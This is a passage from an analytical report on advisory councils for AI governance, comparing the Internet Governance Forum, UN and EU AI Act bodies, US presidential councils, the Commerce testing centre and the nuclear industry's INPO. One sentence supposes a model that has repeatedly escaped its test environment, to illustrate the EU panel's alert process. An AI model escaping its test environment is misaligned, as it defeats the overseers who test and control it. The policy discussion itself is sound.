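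The council would also need to work much faster than the Basel Committee, which expects to publish its reviews of the EU's and America's revised risk-weighting rules in the second quarter of 2029, more than six years after the rules were due. A review of an AI developer's practices that took that long would cover models nobody used anymore.

### The Internet Governance Forum

In 2005 several governments wanted to end the American government's special role in the domain name system, and the United States refused. As a compromise, the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN conference held that year in Tunis, asked the UN Secretary-General to convene the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) as a place for discussion. Governments, companies, technical organisations and civil society groups can all participate, but the summit gave the forum no oversight function and no part in running the internet.

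Participants in the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) discuss public policy, exchange good practice and look for emerging problems. They do not negotiate an agreed text, but the Swiss IGF's *About the IGF* claims that the forum "informs and inspires those with policy-making power". The IGF's mandate allows recommendations on emerging issues "where appropriate", so the lack of agreed advice is partly a choice. Consensus among thousands of participants would be very hard to reach, and voting would raise the question of who was entitled to vote.

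The UN Secretary-General appoints a Multistakeholder Advisory Group of a few dozen people to plan the annual meeting of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) and choose among the proposed sessions. The group has much of a chair's control over the agenda but no say in what participants conclude. A secretariat in Geneva prepares the meetings, coordinates work between meetings and assists the group, according to Digital Watch's *IGF established*. In 2022 the Secretary-General added a Leadership Panel of prominent people to promote the forum's work to decision-makers.

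Critics call the forum a talk shop. *Recap how the policy governance team participated at the Internet Governance Forum*, from the Berlin research institute HIIG, concedes that the charge is "not unjustified" but knows of no other venue where everyone can join the global debate. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Despite Renewal, the Internet Governance Forum Is Still on Life Support* makes the more damaging criticism that the forum attracts people who cannot influence the bodies that decide, such as the World Trade Organization, and argues that those bodies should become more open. If so, a busy forum could be a sign that its participants lack a better venue. An AI council with a large civil society membership and no link to any official decision would run the same risk.

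Defenders of the forum mainly argue that it shapes decisions made elsewhere. The DNS Research Federation's *Net effects* studied the forum from 2016 to 2023, using nearly 50 interviews with participants and a text analysis of more than 1,000 documents. It found lasting direct and indirect effects on the internet and on policy. Defenders also credit the forum with preparing the ground for the end of American oversight of the domain name system in 2016, which they had discussed there for years beforehand.

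This evidence is weaker than it looks. People who keep attending a forum are likely to think it useful, and the interviews may not have included anyone who had tried it and given up. The domain name case also has other explanations. Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in 2013 made the old arrangement much harder to defend, and working groups organised around ICANN produced the detailed plan. The forum may have made the change easier by letting the parties get used to one another's arguments, but nobody can say whether the change would have failed without it.

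BTW Media's *Why the IGF was useful because it was powerless* offers a different defence, that governments could attend the Internet Governance Forum without giving up sovereignty, and companies could explain their operations without accepting a global licensing authority. That is probably why so many came. But joining a forum is an easy promise to keep. It was one of the few that every AI company studied by Wang and colleagues could show it had kept.

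The UN renewed the Internet Governance Forum's mandate for five years in 2010 and for ten in 2015, as the forum's *The IGF and UN Processes* explains. On 17 December 2025 the General Assembly made the forum permanent in a text adopted by consensus, according to DENIC's *UN General Assembly marks the end of the Internet Governance Year 2025*. India joined the consensus but thought the text lacked ambition, as CircleID's *WSIS+20 a small light of hope in a darkening political landscape* reports.

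The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* also promises the IGF a continuing secretariat and asks the Secretary-General for a proposal on sustainable funding. It tells the IGF to report its results to other UN bodies and calls on those bodies to take the results into account, but they need not reply or explain how they used them. The IGF therefore became permanent but gained little power. Permanence is still valuable because no single official can abolish the IGF, whereas one American secretary could abolish CIPAC, the infrastructure council, with a notice.

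### The UN's AI dialogue and scientific panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI. One of them, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, follows the model of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) fairly closely. Governments, companies and others meet once a year alongside an existing UN event, and the meeting produces a summary by its two co-chairs instead of a negotiated text. The founding resolution scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Governments have a more prominent role than in the IGF, and the Dialogue does not cover military uses of AI.

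The larger change is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, because the IGF has no scientific body of its own. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years and declare their interests. They write an annual report on the evidence about AI's risks and opportunities and present it to the Dialogue. Under the resolution, the report should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Participants in the Dialogue can then argue from a common account of the facts, much as members of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team argue from the same accident reports.

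Unlike the accident investigators behind those reports, the UN panel cannot demand evidence. To learn about an unreleased model, its members depend on published research and whatever the developer chooses to tell them. The United States, where most frontier developers are based, also opposes the panel. In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. An American developer may still cooperate, but its government is unlikely to press it to do so.

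The General Assembly has given the Dialogue one small reporting role. The Assembly's outcome document of December 2025 asks a working group of UN agencies to map their AI training programmes, find gaps, and report on them at the Dialogue's first meeting. UN agencies may take this seriously, because the Assembly is above them. Companies and national governments have no comparable duty to report to the Dialogue.

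### Three bodies around the EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding law, and the European Commission's AI Office enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Three groups without binding power work alongside the office, each with a different job.

| Body | Members | What it can do | What the Commission owes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory Forum | Companies, civil society and academics, with five permanent institutional members | Give opinions on request and publish an annual report | Consultation on some standards and technical specifications |
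| Scientific Panel | Independent experts | Send the AI Office a qualified alert about a model, and support its evaluations | No duty in the Act to investigate |
| Signatory Taskforce | Companies that signed the code of practice | Discuss with the AI Office how to apply the code | No duty in the Act |

The EU AI Act's Advisory Forum is the most conventional of these councils. The Commission chooses its members and must balance commercial with non-commercial interests, and large firms with small ones. The members elect two co-chairs and meet at least twice a year. The permanent members are the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity and three European standards organisations. The forum writes opinions at the request of the Commission or the board of national representatives that also advises on the Act. This limits its power to raise an unwelcome subject, though it can do so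 publicly in its annual report.

The Scientific Panel has a narrower scope but could be much stronger. Its members must be independent of every AI provider, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. The panel may send the AI Office a qualified alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. It may also send one about a model that the Commission has not placed in the Act's "systemic risk" category, which carries extra duties, if it thinks the model belongs there.

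Suppose the panel learns that a model has repeatedly escaped from its test environment. Its alert must name a contact at the company, describe the facts and give reasons. The AI Office informs the national representatives and may then demand documents from the company or test the model itself. If this reveals a serious risk, the Commission can require safeguards or order the company to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The panel's scientists make none of these decisions, but their alert makes it harder for officials to claim later that nobody warned them.

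If the panel needs a company's documents for its work, it can also ask the Commission to demand them, an option the UN's scientists lack. The Commission may refuse the request, but it can compel the company to answer.

The Signatory Taskforce is the closest of the three to a council of developers and officials. It grew out of the code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The AI Office convenes the signatories to discuss how to apply the code.

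Companies have good reason to take these discussions seriously because the AI Office will also judge whether they obey the law. No office with that power takes part in the American signatories' meetings on standards. But the taskforce has no seats for the public or independent scientists. If the companies and the AI Office settled on a lenient reading of the code, the other two bodies might be the only ones in a position to object, and they could do so only if they learned of it.

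By late 2026 none of the three could have much of a record on enforcement. The Commission only began recruiting up to 60 experts for the Scientific Panel in June 2025. The Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect that August, but the Commission's powers to enforce them, and the article on qualified alerts, did not apply until 2 August 2026. The design is promising, but four months is too short to learn whether the panel will issue alerts or the AI Office will act on them.

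### Ranking the powers short of decision

A council is weakest when the recipient may ignore its advice without responding. Founders can strengthen the council without letting it decide anything. The powers below are ordered by how much pressure they can put on the recipient, from least to most.

| Power | What it forces someone to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Right to information | Supply facts to the council | The EU panel's requests through the Commission, in a weak form |
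| Right to publish | Nothing directly, but others can see the advice and who ignores it | The Basel Committee's reviews |
| Act-or-explain duty | Follow the advice or give reasons for refusing | The European Systemic Risk Board |
| Right to trigger an investigation | Examine a specific case | British super-complaints; the EU panel's alerts, if the Commission agrees |

**Information** ranks lowest because whoever receives a request can hand over a document and carry on as before. But a council needs information to use any of the other powers well. The FDA's advisers can vote usefully on a drug because they see the trial results. An AI council that could publish freely but saw only what developers had already announced would mostly be commenting on those announcements.

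Publishing a council's recommendations adds the risk of embarrassment for recipients who ignore them. This works best on recipients who have made specific promises, as the Basel members have, and who care what readers think. It works less well when readers side with the recipient. An American bank regulator who departs from Basel III, for example, may annoy foreign supervisors but please Congress. Publication can also leave the council with less information, since a developer may say less about a failure if its name might appear in a report. A council could reduce this problem by publishing its recommendations immediately and incident details later, without company names.

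An **act-or-explain duty** requires those who receive a recommendation to respond to it, even if they do not follow it. The European Systemic Risk Board, which looks for dangers to the EU's whole financial system, cannot give binding orders, but the governments and regulators that receive its recommendations must report what they have done or justify doing nothing. If the board finds the justification inadequate, it informs the EU's Council and may also tell the European Parliament.

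American transport law imposes a similar duty. When the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days, with reasons for any refusal. In 1988 chemicals started a fire in the cargo hold of an American Airlines jet near Nashville, and the crew landed safely. The NTSB recommended smoke detectors and fire extinguishing systems for holds of that type. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) declined because it judged that the cost outweighed the benefit. In 1996 a fire in the same type of hold brought down the ValuJet flight in Florida. The NTSB named the FAA's failure to require the equipment as one of the causes, and the FAA required it in 1998.

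The duty to explain did not save the 110 people on board, but it left a written refusal that nobody could deny, and the FAA changed its rule within two years of the crash. An AI council should likewise expect that officials who want to refuse its advice will usually find reasons, and that those reasons will matter most after an accident. Officials can also easily satisfy a duty to explain with empty phrases. The charter should therefore set a deadline, require the recipient to answer each recommendation separately, and let the council publish its opinion of the answer. The NTSB gives its opinion by classifying replies as acceptable or unacceptable.

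A **right to trigger an investigation** can achieve more because it leads to new facts, which may persuade people whom the advice did not. In Britain, government-approved consumer groups can make a "super-complaint" about a market, and the competition authority must publish a reasoned response within 90 days. In 2005 Citizens Advice, a charity with no power over banks, complained about payment protection insurance, which banks sold alongside loans and which often paid out little. The authority studied the market and referred it to the Competition Commission, which investigated fully and eventually banned lenders from selling the insurance at the same time as the loan. The process took about five years, though, and an AI council might have only weeks.

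The right to raise a concern is weaker if the recipient can decline to act without giving public reasons. Britain's competition authority may decide against a full investigation, but it has to say why. The AI Act requires the EU's scientists to give reasons for an alert but does not require the Commission to publish its reasons for taking no action. If the Commission is reluctant to act, an alert could therefore achieve less than it would under a strict duty to act or explain. Adding that duty would be a small change. The AI Office could remain free to refuse an investigation but have to explain the refusal in public, leaving out trade secrets.

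Who holds the right to send an alert matters as much as how the right is worded. A developer could use it to trigger an investigation of a competitor just before a release, which would take up the competitor's time even if the alarm were false. The EU avoids this by keeping AI providers off the panel. A council that seats developers could let them report suspicions but let only its independent members decide whether to send an alert. Those members would need enough access to check a suspicion first, which would require either a law or the consent of the developer under suspicion.

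## Reporting to presidents and ministers

A council that reports to a president or minister can get its advice, sometimes within days, to someone who can overrule a department, but it depends on that person's interest, politics and term of office. Recent councils attracted chief executives and worked quickly when a leader wanted results, but most ended or became inactive within about four years.

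### What each side assumes

Supporters of reporting directly to the head of government point out that AI policy involves many departments. A plan for testing models may need commerce officials to run the tests, defence officials to share classified data and the treasury to pay. Only the head of government can order all of them to cooperate. Supporters also expect companies to send more senior people to meet a president than to meet a civil servant.

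Opponents doubt that the access will last. A leader who sets up a council during a scare may lose interest once the scare passes, and a successor may distrust anyone the previous leader chose. Opponents also worry that members may soften unpopular opinions to keep their seats.

An early American example shows both the influence a council can gain by reporting to a president and the risk that he will abolish it. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower brought a committee of scientists into the White House. By the following March, his science advisers backed a civilian space agency, and in July he signed the law that created NASA. But in 1970 Richard Garwin, a physicist who had served on the committee, testified to Congress against a supersonic airliner that President Nixon wanted to fund. After this and other disagreements, Nixon abolished the committee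 in 1973.

### The business councils of 2017

Donald Trump set up two councils of business leaders around the time he first took office. He announced the Strategic and Policy Forum in December 2016, with Stephen Schwarzman of the investment firm Blackstone as chair. The Manufacturing Jobs Initiative followed in January 2017, led by Andrew Liveris of Dow Chemical. Their members included the heads of JPMorgan Chase, General Motors, IBM, Intel and Merck.

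Council members had very good access to the president, but it did not always bring influence. Elon Musk, who sat on both councils, urged Trump to keep the United States in the Paris climate agreement. When Trump announced in June that the country would withdraw, Musk resigned from both councils and Robert Iger of Disney left the Forum.

Membership could also hurt a company. Travis Kalanick of Uber left the Forum in February, after Trump restricted travel from several mainly Muslim countries and many customers deleted the Uber app. In August a man at a white nationalist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, drove a car into counter-protesters and killed a woman. Trump blamed "many sides", and Kenneth Frazier of Merck resigned from the manufacturing council in response. Others followed. On 16 August the Forum's members decided to disband, and Trump then announced that he was ending both councils.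 Neither appears to have published a report.

In this case, the members left before Trump dropped the council, because being seen with him had started to hurt them. Opponents of a direct line usually fear that the leader will be the one to end the arrangement. An AI developer could face similar pressure to leave a council from its own researchers, who can easily find work elsewhere.

A council with staff and a definite task may survive such a crisis better. Eight of the 28 members of the National Infrastructure Advisory Council also resigned that August, partly over Trump's response to Charlottesville, but the remaining members approved a report on cyber threats before the month ended.

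### The AI Safety and Security Board

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to set up an AI Safety and Security Board. The department named the members in April 2024, including the chief executives of Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The board advised the Secretary of Homeland Security, who also chaired it and so received its recommendations directly.

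The board worked quickly. In November 2024, less than seven months after the department named the members, DHS published a framework that it had developed with them on using AI safely in critical infrastructure. The framework divides responsibilities among five groups:

- Cloud and computing providers should vet their suppliers, protect their data centres and watch for suspicious activity.
- AI developers should test for dangerous capabilities and support independent assessments of models that pose greater risks to infrastructure.
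- Infrastructure operators should protect customers' data and be open about how they use AI.
- Civil society groups, including universities, should contribute to research and standards.
- Public bodies should use AI responsibly themselves and support good practice through law and regulation.

All of it was voluntary. It was probably most useful in practice for showing companies what to ask of one another. For instance, an electricity company about to buy a model could ask the developer whether outsiders had assessed it.

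The board had about nine weeks to promote the framework. On 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office, the acting DHS secretary ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees. In his memo, he cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to Defense One's *DHS guts cyber review board as Trump moves against ‘misuse of resources’* (2025). The board formally existed until March, when DHS abolished it along with the infrastructure council CIPAC (*Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees*, 2025).

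Cost was probably not the only reason for the dismissals. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* reports that a department spokesperson said the department would no longer tolerate committees that tried to undermine "the President's agenda". But the memo dismissed the members of every committee at once, so nobody seems to have judged the AI board on its own work. This supports the fear that a successor will discard a predecessor's advisers without looking closely at what they have done.

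The dismissals also interrupted an investigation by the department's Cyber Safety Review Board into a Chinese hack of American telephone networks. An anonymous source told the reporter Eric Geller that the review was "dead", according to Kowatek's *Trump admin fires security board investigating Chinese hack of large ISPs*, a reposted news article. An election might likewise cut short an AI council's investigation of a dangerous model.

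*DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), by someone who had served on or worked with two of the department's committees, predicted that new members would tell Trump what he wanted to hear. This is plausible but hard to test, because officials could also choose agreeable members for less political reasons, such as starting meetings quickly.

Some of the board's ideas outlasted it. Like the board's framework, the White House accord of 2026 calls for dangerous-capability monitoring and outside assessment, and the chief executives of four of its six signatories had served on the board. The framework may have influenced the accord, or the companies may have been willing to make much the same promises both times.

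### The UK AI Council

Britain's AI Council began work in 2019 and ended without a political crisis. The government's archived page, *AI Council*, describes it as a non-statutory committee and lists 19 members, with the technology entrepreneur Tabitha Goldstaub as chair. Two ministers confirmed the appointments. The Office for Artificial Intelligence, a government unit, served as its secretariat.

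Members sat as individuals, so Lila Ibrahim of DeepMind, for example, could in principle contradict her company's position on a policy. This rule suits a council that informs ministers, because it encourages members to say what they think. It works much less well for coordinating companies, because members who speak only for themselves cannot promise that their employers will change their tests.

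The council's best-known work was its *AI Roadmap* of January 2021, which called for a national AI strategy. The government published one that September. According to the archived page, the council contributed significantly to it. The timing is consistent with this, although ministers who had set up an AI council and an AI office may have wanted a strategy anyway.

The council held its last meeting on 21 June 2023. The same party was still in power, so a change of ruling party cannot explain the closure. The government invited the members to continue as individual expert advisers, which let it keep drawing on their knowledge but ended their joint recommendations. A minister can ignore one adviser's doubts more easily than a published recommendation from all 19 members.

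By then the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had turned to another body. His government had announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most advanced models, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, reported directly to Sunak and the technology secretary. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, survived Labour's election victory in 2024, and later became the AI Security Institute (AISI). Reporting directly to a prime minister therefore helped the taskforce grow while the earlier body lost its place, and the taskforce used its early support to hire a permanent technical staff.

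### The National AI Advisory Committee

In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress required the Secretary of Commerce to establish a National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC). NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024) directs the committee to advise the president and a White House office on AI. NIST, the standards institute within the Commerce Department, supports the committee with two full-time staff and about $750,000 a year.

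NAIAC's first members joined in April 2022. The archived list *National AI Advisory Committee* includes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and vice presidents or senior vice presidents from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia. The other four companies, or their parents, had chief executives on the DHS board, which reported only to a cabinet secretary. The recipient's formal rank seems to have mattered less than the prospect of meeting them. NAIAC's required reports reach the president through the Secretary of Commerce, whereas the DHS board met the secretary it advised.

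By May 2024, NAIAC had scheduled its 18th meeting, and its first annual report had proposed 24 actions to the White House (NAIAC, 2024). In November 2023, it recommended a system for reporting harmful events involving AI. Almost three years later, the Super Intelligence Force set out to design its own way for laboratories to report breaches and hacks. NAIAC had identified the problem early, but a good recommendation can go unused until a leader wants it.

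After Trump returned to office, the committee tried to win him over. In a draft report for his administration, NAIAC (2025) covered ten subjects, from jobs to law enforcement, and said it had aligned its advice with the administration's stated priorities. The footnotes repeatedly cite executive orders from his first term. The draft even credits him with signing, in December 2019, the Act that established the committee. Trump actually vetoed the defence bill containing the Act in December 2020, and Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021. He signed the previous year's defence bill on the date given in the draft, so the committee probably confused the two bills.

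The draft raised at least one awkward subject by recommending more money for NIST and the government's AI Safety Institute, which was created under Biden. But it presented safety research as a way to strengthen American leadership. Advisers can reasonably adapt their arguments to a new audience, but outsiders cannot tell whether the members also left out advice because they expected Trump to dislike it.

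In March 2025 the committee voted to finalize the report. A person familiar with the document said it would go to NIST and the Commerce Secretary before the White House, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI advisory committee has voted to finalize transition recommendations* (2025). The terms of 23 of the 25 members on the archived list ended in April, and the other two had left earlier.

NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, a web page updated in July 2026, listed no upcoming meetings. It still invited nominations but told readers to write in for the names of the current members. This strongly suggests that the committee had become inactive, although it may still have had members waiting for a meeting.

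### The president's science advisers in 2026

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) has the most direct access to the president of any current American body that seats AI executives. Presidents usually re-establish it and choose their own members. Trump re-established it in January 2025 but appointed no one until 25 March 2026, 14 months later (White House, *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors*, 2026).

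The council's co-chairs are Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the investor David Sacks. The co-chair posts go with two White House jobs, one of them special adviser for AI and crypto, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by GAO, the audit office of Congress. A senior adviser to Trump told Fox Business that Sacks would "always" be the AI and crypto czar (*Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*), but AP reports that by November he had stepped down from that job while remaining on the council. His influence seems to depend more on Trump's confidence than on his title.

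The first 13 members included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sergey Brin of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and the investor Marc Andreessen, according to The Insider's Russian-language article *Трамп назначил своих советников по ИИ, среди них Цукерберг, Брин и Хуанг*. The physicist John Martinis was among the few scientists. No one on the list came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Musk's xAI, though the council may have up to 24 members and the White House promised more appointments.

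The Insider singles out Anthropic's absence. A month before the appointments, the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by declaring it a supply-chain risk. Trump may have had other reasons for leaving Amodei out, but a developer watching this could easily conclude that it might lose a seat by publicly disagreeing with the government.

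Under Biden, PCAST's co-chairs were the president's science adviser and two academics, Frances Arnold of the California Institute of Technology and Maria Zuber of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. PCAST's *Meeting Minutes* (2025) records a meeting at which Biden's council considered a report on how AI could help scientific research. PCAST also reported to the next president, who chose a technology investor and an official to lead it instead of university scientists.

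At its first meeting in October, the Super Intelligence Force, which itself answers to Trump and his chief of staff, asked PCAST for a report on AI risk. Gold lists the three areas it will cover:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses
- control of models and accountability for them

The commission shows how quickly a body close to the president can get a serious task. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, the White House said the task force would also consult consumer and civil liberties groups, so PCAST need not be the task force's only source of advice.

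The council's independence is more doubtful. Several members lead companies that develop AI or sell chips for it, and a report recommending strict controls could cost all of them money. None of the first 13 members is known chiefly for work on biosecurity, so PCAST will probably need outside experts for that part of the report.

### How the councils ended

The six bodies differ in who created them and in what stopped their work.

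| Body | Created by | Reported to | Lifetime | Main output | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic and Policy Forum | Trump, as president-elect | Trump | December 2016 to August 2017 | Meetings; no known report | Members disbanded it, and Trump announced its end |
| Manufacturing Jobs Initiative | Trump | Trump | January to August 2017 | Meetings; no known report | Members resigned, and Trump closed it |
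| AI Safety and Security Board | DHS, on Biden's order | Secretary of Homeland Security | April 2024 to January 2025; formally March 2025 | Framework for AI in infrastructure | A new administration dismissed the members |
| UK AI Council | British ministers | Ministers | 2019 to June 2023 | *AI Roadmap* and other reports | The government replaced it with individual advisers |
| NAIAC | Commerce Secretary, as Congress required | President and a White House AI office | Since April 2022; apparently inactive by July 2026 | Annual reports and many recommendations | No formal end; most terms expired in April 2025 |
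| PCAST under Trump | Trump, by executive order | President | Since January 2025; members since March 2026 | AI risk report, commissioned October 2026 | Still in place |

The three shortest-lived bodies each lasted less than a year, and no law required them to exist. Trump's decisions or conduct contributed to the end of all three, so the table is better evidence about one unusual president than about presidents in general. The British council also ended early, which suggests that the problem is wider, but its members lost far less when it ended.

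### Whether a law helps

A law requiring a council made the council harder to abolish, but the government could still dismiss its members. The DHS notice of March 2025 covered only "discretionary" committees, those that no law required, but the dismissals in January had also affected committees required by law. Congress had required the department to have an Aviation Security Advisory Committee to advise the government on protecting air travel. The department could not abolish the committee but removed its members, so nobody was left to carry out its legal duties.

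NAIAC's legal protection was weak, as its charter shows. The Act exempts the committee from the FACA rule that ends most committees after two years, but the Secretary of Commerce appoints the members, can dismiss them at will and chooses the chair. A federal officer calls the meetings. The charter requires two a year but has no provision for what happens if nobody calls one. NAIAC must report to the president and ten committees of Congress only once every three years, so the government could leave it idle for a long time before a report was overdue.

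Leaving a committee dormant still has some advantages over abolishing it. NAIAC's charter runs until September 2028, and a Commerce Secretary who wanted advice could appoint members without asking Congress for a new law. But an inactive committee can give the impression that oversight is in place. In September 2025, five months after most of NAIAC's known members' terms had ended, GAO counted it among ten groups with a role in overseeing or advising on the government's use of AI.

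A law protects a council better if it divides the power of appointment among several people. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on AI, with 15 members. Members of Congress chose 12 of them, the Secretary of Defense two and the Secretary of Commerce one, so no single official could have removed all the members. The commission began under Trump, published its final report under Biden in March 2021 and closed on schedule that October. Its short, fixed term also helped, because it never had to ask a new administration for renewal.

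### The Commerce Department's testing centre

A recent change at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which takes part in the voluntary reviews of new models, raises the same question about government experts. The centre opened under Biden as the AI Safety Institute. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand* reports that in June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the industry's main government contact for testing. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

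On 8 November 2026 AP reported that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. AP cited two former government officials who knew about the discussions and spoke anonymously to protect current staff from reprisals. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre.

An earlier report described a more formal change, in which the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays this from The Information, which cited an unnamed White House official who blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. An unnamed senior Commerce official said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier,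 which would have been around April. The two reports may describe stages of one arrangement, but nobody has confirmed this publicly.

The centre was already in difficulty. Its budget is $10 million a year, which AP puts at about an eighth of what Britain's AISI receives. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says AISI has almost six times the centre's funding and more than three times its staff. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer says people attributed the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His replacement resigned within months, and the head of NIST is now acting director.

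According to Transformer, the administration in June stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. In August, members of Congress began asking why. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, although it is one of the companies whose models the centre tests.

Critics told AP they feared that the White House could alter the centre's findings or play them down to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, argued that the administration was treating model safety as a matter of national security and secrecy, to the detriment of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. For instance, if the centre found that a popular model leaked personal data, officials who saw their job mainly as competing with China might be slow to tell the public.

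Others told AP that closeness to Trump could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. They have a case, because the centre had not been influential while it was at a distance from the White House. Transformer reports that earlier in 2026 the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The centre appears to have tested a model days before Anthropic took it offline, but its findings seem to have had little effect. Instead, people with access to Trump, including Sacks, Wiles and several business leaders, fought over the decision. Experts working beside them might at least have had a chance to correct a technical mistake.

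The timing does not show which side is right. The centre lost its director and stopped publishing before anyone reported the new arrangement, so being formally part of the Commerce Department had not protected it. But if the Commerce official's account is correct, White House officials were helping to manage the centre from about April, two months before it stopped publishing. Closeness to the White House may have contributed to the halt. Outsiders also cannot check whether findings were altered unless they see the reports.

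Britain offers some evidence that an institute can be close to a leader and still have some of its findings published. AISI has no regulatory powers, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer notes that documents OpenAI and Anthropic published about recent models list several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by the American centre. AISI has far more money and staff, which probably explains much of the difference.

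The American arrangement also gives a few officials several jobs each. Kratsios co-chairs the council writing the AI risk report. He and Cairncross would oversee officials from the centre that tests the models, and Cairncross also helps lead the task force's work on the accord. These overlaps could make it easy to use test results in policy. But if Kratsios misunderstood or dismissed a result, the risk report might repeat his mistake instead of correcting it.

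A June 2026 draft bill in Congress would authorize the centre in law with $100 million a year, ten times its present budget, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The money would let the centre hire more testers, but NAIAC's experience suggests that being established in law would not be enough to keep it useful. Congress could also require the centre to publish each assessment by a fixed date, without security-sensitive details, and send the full version to the relevant committees at the same time. The president could still receive the findings first but would not be the only person to see them.

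## Reporting to company executives, and bodies that can impose costs

A council that reports to chief executives gives its findings to the people who can act on them fastest. A company can change its own test procedures within days, while a president may need a department, a budget or a law. But the chief executive may be part of the problem, and outsiders may never learn that the company ignored a warning. American nuclear utilities have used this reporting line since 1979. Their experience suggests that it works well with executives who want to improve, and poorly with others unless someone can penalize them for ignoring the advice.

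### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Eighteen months earlier the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators there made a similar mistake but noticed it in time, and nobody made sure that staff at other plants learned from it.

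After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny urged the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. Before the end of the year, the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company with a nuclear plant joined. Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any plant could close all of them.

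INPO's main tool is the plant evaluation, which takes place about every two years.

1. A team of about 20 people, some on loan from other utilities, spends roughly two weeks at the plant. They watch operators and maintenance crews at work as well as checking records.
2. INPO's leaders present the findings to the utility's chief executive, and the company replies with a plan to correct the weaknesses.
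3. INPO gives the plant an overall grade from 1, the best, to 5.
4. At a closed annual meeting of chief executives, the head of INPO shows the plants' grades by name.

Executives told Rees how uncomfortable it was to sit among their peers with a plant near the bottom of the list. The grades also gave them information they might not have had, since many had made their careers in coal and oil plants and left nuclear operations to their engineers. Even an executive who could not judge a maintenance report could see that a neighbouring utility had a 1 and their own had a 4.

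Reactor owners also face financial pressure. Federal rules require them to carry insurance for stabilizing and cleaning up a plant after an accident. Their main insurer is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by the utilities, which expects its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident harms the public and the damage exceeds the plant owner's insurance, the owners of all other reactors must contribute, and their share can now exceed $150 million per reactor. This spreads a careless owner's loss, but it also gives every other owner a financial reason to watch that owner.

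INPO cannot fine a utility or close a plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can do both.

### Peach Bottom

The Philadelphia Electric Company ran two reactors at Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania. According to Rees, INPO repeatedly found serious weaknesses there during the 1980s and raised them with the company's senior executives. The company promised improvements, but the problems persisted.

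On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the company to shut the plant down. Control room operators had been sleeping on duty, or otherwise not paying attention, for at least five months. The NRC had inspectors based at the plant but learned of this from a tip.

The company's first plans for restarting the plant concentrated on the operators. Zack Pate, who then led INPO, thought this missed the cause. In January 1988 he wrote to the company that its corporate management was mainly at fault, and INPO pressed the matter with the board of directors. The company's president resigned soon afterwards, and its chairman retired early. The NRC allowed the first reactor to restart in April 1989, two years after the shutdown. It also fined the company $1.25 million, a small sum next to the cost of replacing the plant's electricity. Philadelphia Electric later paid more than $100 million to settle claims by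 other utilities that owned shares in Peach Bottom.

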